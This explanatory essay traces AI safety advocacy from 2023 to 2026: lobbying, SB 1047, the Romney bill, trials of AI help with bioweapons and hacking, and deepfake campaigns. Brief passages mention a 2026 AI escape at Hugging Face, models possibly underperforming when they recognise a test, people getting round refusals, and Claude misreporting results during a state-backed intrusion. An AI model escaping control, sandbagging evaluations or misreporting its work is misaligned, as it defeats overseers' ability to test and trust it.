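CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, explained the choice of topics in a fundraising appeal in spring 2025. He described the panels as mainly a way to meet congressional staff, and he thought that close attention to any aspect of AI usually revealed some of the more threatening ones. CAIP had held 406 congressional meetings by then. When it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, it usually got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When it proposed mandatory security audits, offices invited it back and asked it to edit bills.

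Green-Lowe's account is useful first-hand evidence that security language made staff more willing to listen, but he was asking for money when he gave it. He was also comparing two policies rather than two descriptions of the same policy, and staff may have disliked the ban itself. He was startled by how many staff had never heard that AI could be catastrophic, so ignorance may have been as great an obstacle as hostility.

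The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) continued to warn about dangerous AI while also appealing to American leadership. In *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*, it told potential donors that federal law was the only reliable way to limit companies' ability to build "dangerously advanced AI". In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), written for Congress, it described three modest proposals on cybersecurity, emergency planning and whistleblowers as a way to demonstrate American leadership.

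The division was not strict, however. In its *Response to OSTP RFI* (March 2025), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked the Trump administration for "third-party national security audits" and also warned that a total loss of control over AI could kill millions of people.

### California's SB 1047

The most important bill that any of these groups sponsored in 2024 was California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047), which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, lists the sponsors as the Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and the youth group Encode Justice. The early draft would have created a state Frontier Model Division and required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Legislators later removed the division but kept the shutdown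 requirement.

The final text applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which the bill's drafters defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that the model helped someone to make or use
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
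- the same toll from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

They left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The item about limited human oversight describes loss of control in terms a prosecutor would recognise, and a legislator could vote for it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

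Opponents still saw the bill as a response to doomsday fears. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the existential risk behind it as an illusion. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential dangers and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. The bill's list of harms did not include the word "extinction", but people already knew about its backers, one of which was the sister organisation of the group that had published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

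The concrete definitions may have helped widen the coalition. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter lists more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several unions and the National Organization for Women among the supporters. The Action Fund paid $501,237 in lobbying fees in 2024, after paying none in 2023.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models caused harm. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was being used in a risky setting.

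Politics probably mattered too. The Center for AI Policy's *Politico* (2024) quotes the news site's judgement that the bill's defeat showed the strength of the "powerful forces arrayed against regulation". Green-Lowe told Politico that the bill would have spurred Congress to act.

### From the Romney framework to S.5616

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a short framework on extreme AI risks and sent it to Schumer's group, which released its own plan a month later. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, the framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from future frontier models and left open which agency would be in charge. Romney said that AI came with "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large".

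On 19 December the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, S.5616. Romney reused his sentence in the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, but ended it at "national security". The quotation may have been shortened for unrelated reasons, but the cut suited the new title, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

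The senators had encountered the security argument before the 2024 campaigns. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* cites in its findings a September 2023 Senate hearing on threats to national security, after which Romney spoke of the fright in his soul.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a budget of $50 million. Its head, a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary, would have needed national security experience. The office would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which Gladstone's sample cap began. The models also had to be available to American users and either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations.

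Owners of the largest data centres would have to report the centres' locations to the office. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days at full speed. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have to check the identity of foreign customers.

Before releasing a covered model, the developer would run what the senators called a "take-home test", designed by the office, and submit the results. The test would compare a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear (CBRN) or cyber threat with and without the model. Researchers call the difference uplift.

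The Under Secretary could then open a review and would have 90 days to complete it. If the safeguards were inadequate, the office could prohibit the release, but it would have to give reasons, and the company could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The senators compared this process to that of CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies. They promised a presumption of approval, and under the bill releasing a model would be illegal only if the office had prohibited it.

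Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day. These penalties applied to a narrow set of risks. The senators expressly barred the office from requiring tests for anything except CBRN and cyber risks. The bill does not include the terms "loss of control" or "misalignment", which usually refers to an AI system having goals that its makers did not intend.

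Under that clause, the office created by S.5616 could not have tested for loss of control without a new law, which matters a great deal to advocates who accept a weapons-testing office in the hope that it will later do so. The bill would have required the office to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years and report to Congress, so officials could have asked for wider powers. The cyber tests might also have caught some of the abilities a system would need to escape, since breaking out of a closed network takes hacking skill. But the review would have begun only when a company wanted to give outsiders access to a model, so a system that escaped while its makers were still testing it, as in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, could have done damage before the review began.

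### How supporters described the bill

The headline of MacKenzie's announcement of ARI's support, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, is hard to reconcile with the bill's title. ARI wrote that the bill guarded against "the misuse and misalignment" of frontier models, and Carson called it the first comprehensive legislation on the existential risks of AI. The headline is defensible on misuse, since an engineered pandemic could conceivably threaten humanity's existence. But ARI was wrong to say that the bill guarded against misalignment, unless it was counting on the biennial studies.

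In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Green-Lowe praised the bill's protection against weapons of mass destruction and automated cyberattacks. He said it would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", but acknowledged that it came too late for that Congress, which ended two weeks later.

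In his appeal the following spring, Green-Lowe wrote that Romney's bill made no provision for AI that was misaligned with human values or for AI that upset the global balance of power. Most of the appeal's readers shared his fears about superintelligence. CAIP's own model law included emergency powers for use if a system escaped human control. He had just revised that law to attract Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy.

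## How strong was the evidence behind warnings of biological and cyber misuse?

The review office in Romney's bill could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Advocates who framed AI risk as a security issue relied heavily on two of these, engineered pathogens and hacking. Federal law already covered both, and agencies such as the FBI investigated them, so officials could start work without a new mandate.

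Officials could also ask for a number, because researchers can measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people with a task. If 10% of one group succeed with only a web browser, and 20% of a similar group succeed with a browser and a model, the model has doubled the success rate. Researchers can't measure the risk of human extinction with an experiment like this. Measuring uplift had a drawback for advocates because the result could be small, as it was in early 2024.

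### Amodei's forecast

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, false information and lost privacy were already present. Within two to three years, he warned of grave threats to national security, because people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, above all through biology. Systems that might threaten humanity as a whole, the subject of the extinction statement he had signed two months earlier, would come later.

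He stressed the middle group because, he wrote, long-term risks were too abstract and distant to approach easily through policy, so it might be best to begin with nearer ones that "serve as practice for them". The tests he wanted Congress to require would prioritize national security but could also measure whether a system could escape control. He made the institution-building argument for security framing in public, well before most advocates adopted it.

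Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity specialists. Some steps in causing harm with biology require expertise unavailable from Google or textbooks. The team found that the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He estimated a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the product was growing about six- to twentyfold a year. If that continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps by some time between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

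Senators of both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). But they had to take the study largely on trust, because Amodei, understandably, described it only in outline and offered details in private briefings. He also ran a company that would benefit if the government treated it as a responsible supplier of a dangerous technology. Outsiders could not check his claim until two teams published controlled tests the following January.

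### RAND's red teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists. They formed twelve teams of three, usually with one strategist, one person who knew biology and one who knew language models. Each team received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, and had seven weeks to write a plan of attack. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models.

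Four biologists and four security specialists scored every plan from 1, unworkable, to 9, flawless. The biologists judged whether the science would work, and the security specialists judged whether the operation would. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both to work. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, for a combined score of √(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88, which overrates a plan whose science was close to unworkable.

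| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64, against a usual threshold of 0.05). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to carry out.

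The scores in the table show no clear pattern, and the researchers concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had access to a model. The results of three extra teams supported this. Two had little experience of either biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the fifteen despite having a model. The third, made up of people skilled at getting round a model's refusals, came first. However, a smaller panel judged its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores, and its success came mostly from careful reading of the scientific literature.

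Model A refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The comparison group had only four teams, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models. Mouton and colleagues claimed only that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models of summer 2023, and they wrote that they had not measured by how much.

### OpenAI's trial

The second test, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger and shorter. Half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Researchers randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. In a single session of up to five hours, participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat,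 and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 higher than students without it. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get round its refusals. The trial therefore cannot show whether experts gained more because they knew more or because their version refused fewer questions.

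None of the differences was statistically significant, partly because the researchers corrected for comparing the groups on many measures and tasks. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons each would have to reach 0.5% instead of 5%. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that if they had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the result would have been significant.

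Critics objected to this, as Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. OpenAI's team partly agreed, writing that statistical conventions exist mainly to prevent false alarms, whereas in an early warning test, missing a danger is the greater concern. With only 25 people in each group, the study could detect a very large effect but little else. It was fair to read the data as showing "at most a mild uplift," but it was also possible that GPT-4 had given experts real help.

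The researchers were also surprised by how much dangerous information they found online without AI. Since bioterrorism is still rare, they suspected that the real obstacles were laboratory access and skill. Mouton and colleagues suspected the same, and noted that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering fifty years involved a biological weapon, and that the median death toll of those attacks was zero.

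### The marginal-risk objection

Within weeks, people who wanted to keep publishing model weights had a theory to cite as well as the two studies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what web searches, existing software and closed models already allow. By that measure, a chatbot that repeats Wikipedia adds almost no risk, even if its transcripts look frightening.

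"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" set out six steps for assessing a threat. An analyst should describe the attacker and the method, estimate the risk that exists without open models, list the existing defences, show what open models add, assess how easily society could adapt, and state the assumptions. The paper applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, including one on biology and one on hacking, and found six incomplete. It stressed that the six were not necessarily wrong, but that they could not by themselves show any added risk from open models.

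"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed how much risk open models added in two cases. It concluded that they added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the models too. But it found considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, which had already hurt many victims. By this test, the national security case against open models was weaker than the case based on deepfakes.

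Several of the 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla or GitHub, which publish or host open models or software, although most were academics or nonprofit researchers. They set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Their framework therefore did not cover loss of control, but it was a useful check on claims about terrorists.

Legislators accepted some of the logic, as SB 1047's exception for easily found information and the "take-home test" in Romney's bill both show.

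Those who wanted limits on open weights had several replies:

- The samples were small. With four teams in RAND's comparison group and 25 people in each of OpenAI's, a finding of "no significant difference" left room for a real one.
- The models were old. Results from 2023 could not reveal much about systems that Amodei expected to be several times more powerful each year.
- Both studies tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work. This objection also helps the sceptics, and Walsh thought that even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement because nobody had tried to make anything. But a model might also help at the laboratory bench, for instance by working out why an experiment had failed, and neither study looked for that.

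The choice of baseline is another problem. If each new model made an attacker 10% more effective than the one before, and every developer compared its model only with the last, each release would look harmless, yet after ten of them attackers would be about 2.6 times as effective. Developers do make comparisons of this kind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test of whether the company's new model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a model that anyone can already download. The trial was small, the researchers did not regard it as statistically significant, and they used it as only one piece of evidence. The comparison is reasonable for a single company, which cannot take Kimi K3 off the internet, but it does not measure how much the field as a whole has increased attackers' abilities.

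*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had already argued that some models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should hold back a model if its threats outweighed its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues agreed that nobody can recall published weights. The two camps were closer than their supporters suggested, and disagreed mainly about who should have to prove what before a release.

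President Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department for a report on AI models with open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published one in July 2024. The agency concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions at that time, or to rule them out for the future. It accepted that the danger might grow, and advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act. The conclusion was a clear setback for supporters of a ban, which the Gladstone report had urged the government to consider four months earlier.

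### What the models could do by 2025

The knowledge gap that Amodei had described was closing about as fast as he had predicted. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), which tests AI models. By 2026, frontier models were scoring about 52% on a virology test on which experts averaged about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

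In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 because of concern about chemical and biological weapons, according to *Bioweapons*, an unsigned online reference page. Anthropic's later risk report lists these protections, which include classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, monitoring afterwards, access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection of the model's weights against theft. Nearly all of them depend on the company running the model on computers it controls. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the classifiers and, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

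Anthropic's own tests suggest why it acted. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials with human participants. In 2024 Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 among 30 experts. A year later, participants with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, and participants with the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. These ratios were descriptive and came from small groups, and the trials measured written work.

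### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of whether such help carries over to physical work. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, as Amodei's two to three years began to run out, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave half of them the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The others had the internet without AI. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled the work of producing a virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

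Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that models hindered people, to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

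The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of people without models to finish, and 40.4% of people with them. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many specialists and practised forecasters also overestimated what a novice could do with a chatbot in 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 of them, whose average forecasts were 12% without a model and 27% with one.

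Sceptics took the result as proof that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing, protects the public. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND went back to the transcripts to check. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a task that began with choosing materials, which needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people with models requested the right materials. But many of them had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that only 33 used the right ones. Of those 33, 29 also chose a suitable method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

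So bad advice from the models accounted for part of the failure, and models released in 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. This makes the trial less reassuring, although any claim about what a new trial would find is still a prediction. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, governments should not rely on people's lack of laboratory skill to prevent misuse.

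### Experts, novices and work on a screen

Language models seem to help much more with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, among 57 novices given eight sets of biology questions and exercises, those with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

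Most of this research concerns novices, perhaps because a lone amateur with a chatbot makes a vivid warning. Experts are fewer, but they are better equipped and already closer to being dangerous. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The exercise had 33 participants, and the difference was statistically significant, unlike those found in 2024. However, the assessors did not consider any plan fully workable, and none of the laboratory trials has tested experts.

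The evidence is mixed. The team that compared the published trials also ran a much larger one, with 527 red teams and 67 specialist judges. It found uplift below the team's threshold for concern overall, slightly above it for radiological threats, and least worrying for biology. Such a threshold is a judgement about how much help is too much, and there is no agreed figure. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and perform below their real ability, which would make low results less reassuring.

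There is little recorded evidence of actual misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's caution that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats". Two involved research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some scientists do this legitimately, and the company admitted that it is hard to tell intent. It was more worried that people linked to hostile states kept getting round its access controls, whereas the 2023 warnings had been about amateur terrorists.

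### Hacking

Biology received more attention than hacking in the early warnings. Amodei gave senators the findings of a long study on biology, but said only that he suspected something similar might be possible for cyber, chemical and nuclear misuse. Kapoor and colleagues examined the question in early 2024 and knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically.

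The cyber warnings came true sooner. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude carried out most of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded, though it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets. By September 2026 the company believed that elaborate attacks no longer required sophisticated skills and that lone individuals could pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (Ortutay, 2026).

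Only one of the cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that Anthropic (2026) described in that report involved a model from its two most capable families, Fable and Mythos. The others involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The documented harm therefore came almost entirely from models below the frontier, which a rule aimed only at the largest training runs might miss. The cases do not show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service and chose cases that were notable. It also did not measure what the same attackers could have done without Claude, which is needed to estimate marginal risk.

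One reason for the faster change in hacking is that a hacker can run a model's code at once, watch it fail and ask for a better version, whereas a biologist who gets good advice from a model still has to do the experiment. Success on a computer test is therefore a much better guide to real ability in hacking than in biology. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a loss of control, but it depended on the same skills that worry people who study misuse.

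Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the risk was low on the explicit assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. Anthropic has since tried to make that assumption true by restricting who may use its strongest models. In November 2026 it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos and show that they work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. This gives defenders a head start that lasts only until someone publishes an open model of similar ability or steals the weights.

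### Were the warnings early, exaggerated or right?

The warnings about biological misuse in 2023 and 2024 were early, and the popular versions were exaggerated. The models available then gave at most slight help, and the idea that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a bioterrorist still lacked laboratory support in mid-2025. Amodei's more careful version has proved more accurate. He said that existing models were unreliable but later ones would not be, and by 2026 models outscored virologists on difficult questions and gave experts measurable help with planning. His claim that later models would fill in "all the missing pieces" remains unproven, since even experts with the best assistance have not produced a fully workable plan in published tests.

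The sceptics were right about the evidence in 2024, and right to insist on comparing AI's help with what people could already find on the internet. Those who treated a null result as a lasting fact about AI were wrong, since the RAND and OpenAI researchers had both warned that better models might change it. A sensible official could have concluded that testing was worth funding but a ban on open weights was premature, which is roughly what the Commerce Department advised.

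The warnings about hacking were right and, if anything, understated. Advocates had put most of their effort into biological misuse, which was harder to demonstrate, perhaps because a pandemic is closer to an extinction threat than a data breach is. Many of the people they wanted to persuade are now convinced about biology as well. In a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, reported by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Amodei had given the Senate almost exactly the same timeframe three years earlier.

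## Why did AI safety groups campaign on deepfakes and elections?

Deepfakes already had victims, while warnings about engineered pathogens relied on forecasts and small trials. In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had used AI to make sexual images of them. In January 2024, Democrats in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. By then, several organisations whose main worry was human extinction were campaigning for a ban on deepfakes.

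*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) defines a deepfake as an AI-generated voice, image or video that depicts someone without their consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. This excludes obvious satire and actors who license their own likeness. Miotti and Wasil both worked at ControlAI, the nonprofit that also proposes licences for frontier models. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, writes in *Deepfake Defences* that deepfakes can demean, defraud or disinform. The campaigners warned about all three, though the evidence was much better for the first two.

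### Deepfakes as a bridge issue

A bridge issue is a harm people already feel whose remedy could set a precedent for dealing with a larger one. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, explained the idea in a January 2024 interview with Time, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. He thought humanity might have less than ten years before AI overwhelmed it. He wanted governments to deal with deepfakes first because nearly everyone agrees they are bad.

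Leahy also thought that deepfakes and artificial general intelligence were similar problems, because in both cases a few companies build a technology that can hurt many people and face no penalty when it does. He argued that punishing users is not enough, and compared his remedy to the law on child sexual abuse material, which also punishes those who produce, distribute and host it.

He was open about wanting to go further. In the same interview he called for an international agreement to stop AI training runs above a certain amount of computing power, and he described both proposals as first steps. He also worried about laws with "symbolic value" that "don't actually do anything". By his own reasoning, campaigning on deepfakes would lead to those further steps only if the new laws put duties on the companies that build AI models. It would also help if people who joined because of deepfakes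 went on to support measures against catastrophe.

### The campaigns of early 2024

ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. Months earlier, Miotti and Wasil had published one paper on policies to prevent extinction and another proposing a treaty to cap computing power. In *Campaign against Deepfakes*, ControlAI claims the support of 64 legislators from Westminster and the devolved parliaments, a motion in the Scottish Parliament that backed the group by name, and a coalition "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". Its *Campaign Statement* lists supporters ranging from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservatives Miriam Cates and Danny Kruger, and including Jess Phillips, who in July 2024 became the minister responsible for tackling violence against women.

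The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a moratorium on giant AI models a year earlier, launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024. The institute's *Protecting Against Deepfakes* lists partners including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Encode Justice and Christian Partnership. The institute also analysed the bills before Congress and urged legislators to focus on the developers whose models make deepfakes possible. In August, the singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance joined the campaign (Cumming 2024, *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*).

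Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had written about AI and human extinction, organised an open letter called "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain". It came out on 21 February 2024, and its signatories made three demands, which PR Newswire (2024) summarises:

- make deepfake child pornography fully criminal, even when the children are fictional
- set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps to spread them
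- require software developers and distributors to prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and make them liable if users can too easily get round the safeguards

More than 300 people had signed the letter when it came out, and more than 850 had signed two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had both signed the extinction statement, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, known for her work on bias in AI. In 2023, researchers worried about extinction and researchers worried about bias had often accused each other of focusing on the wrong problem, but people from both groups signed this call for a law against deepfakes.

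The coalition behind the letter was broad, but a few AI safety groups did much of the organising. The Center for AI Safety helped prepare or promote the letter, and the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI promoted it through email campaigns.

### Liability from developer to user

Making a deepfake usually involves four parties. A developer trains a model, and a provider, often the same company, offers it to the public, sometimes after adjusting it to make better fakes. A user requests the fake, and a cloud company supplies the computing power unless the user's own computer is powerful enough. There are few developers and billions of possible users, so Miotti and Wasil thought that laws aimed only at users would always fail. They proposed duties for everyone in the chain, and most of these duties resemble those that safety groups wanted for frontier models.

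| Party | Duty in the deepfake proposal | Similar proposal for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop the model from making deepfakes, show that users cannot easily undo this, and keep illegal images out of the training data | SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
| Provider or host | Monitor users, detect abuse and cut off abusers | The Gladstone report's possible ban on publishing powerful weights |
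| Cloud company | Verify customers and look for misuse | Identity checks on foreign customers in Romney's bill |
| User | Face prosecution and claims for damages | Existing criminal law |

Developers and providers would be liable for negligence, so a court would ask whether they had taken reasonable steps, not simply whether somebody had made a deepfake. Miotti and Wasil pointed to precedents in other industries. Makers of satellite navigation chips must ensure that the chips stop working above certain speeds, to prevent their use in weapons. Banks must verify their customers and report suspicious payments.

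The duty on providers had the largest consequence for the AI industry, because a company that lets people download its model, as the makers of the deepfake program DeepFaceLab do, could not comply. Miotti and Wasil wanted providers to offer models only through interfaces, so that they could withdraw access. Publishing the weights of a capable image generator would therefore have become legally risky, and perhaps impossible. Deepfakes were also the strongest case for such a rule, because they were the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues had found that open models added considerable risk.

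Time's interviewer pointed out that usually nobody can tell from an image which system produced it. Leahy answered that the threat of liability would be enough, because a developer would take it into account before releasing a model. But the penalty would have to be large. If a fake does damage D and courts trace a share p of fakes to the developer, the developer expects to pay p × F for each one, where F is the penalty. That covers the full damage only if F equals D ÷ p. With one fake in fifty traced, the penalty would have to be fifty times the damage, and few courts would award that without a statute.

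Liability after the event would also work much worse against the risks that Leahy cared about most. A company that had caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The deepfake proposal's duty to take precautions before release does carry over to those risks, but legislators would have to extend it to different models, because people can make convincing fakes with systems far smaller than those that SB 1047 would have covered.

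### The elections of 2024

About half the world's population lived in countries that held elections in 2024, and campaigners warned that deepfakes threatened democracy. The New Hampshire robocall was their main example. Miotti and Wasil predicted that under existing law the person behind the call might face charges, but nobody else in the supply chain would face consequences.

They were partly right. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that had transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025. ElevenLabs, whose voice-cloning software he had paid someone to use, paid nothing, and the FCC had no power over AI developers. *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024) reports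 that 66% of Americans polled thought ElevenLabs should be liable.

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and ElevenLabs, so the accord covered both developers and platforms. The companies promised to work on ways to detect and label such content, to respond to it quickly and to share what they learned. They did not promise to ban it, and the accord provided no way to penalise a company that did nothing.

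State legislators focused on the people who spread fakes. Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and Washington, Minnesota and Michigan followed in 2023, according to Lazzaro (2024), in *Lawmakers declare war on deepfakes*. A South Carolina bill would have banned distributing deepfakes of candidates within 90 days of an election. Lazzaro pointed out that such penalties come only after the fake has circulated, when millions of people may already believe it. Some of the laws have also been challenged in court. X sued to block Minnesota's, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws passed in 2024.

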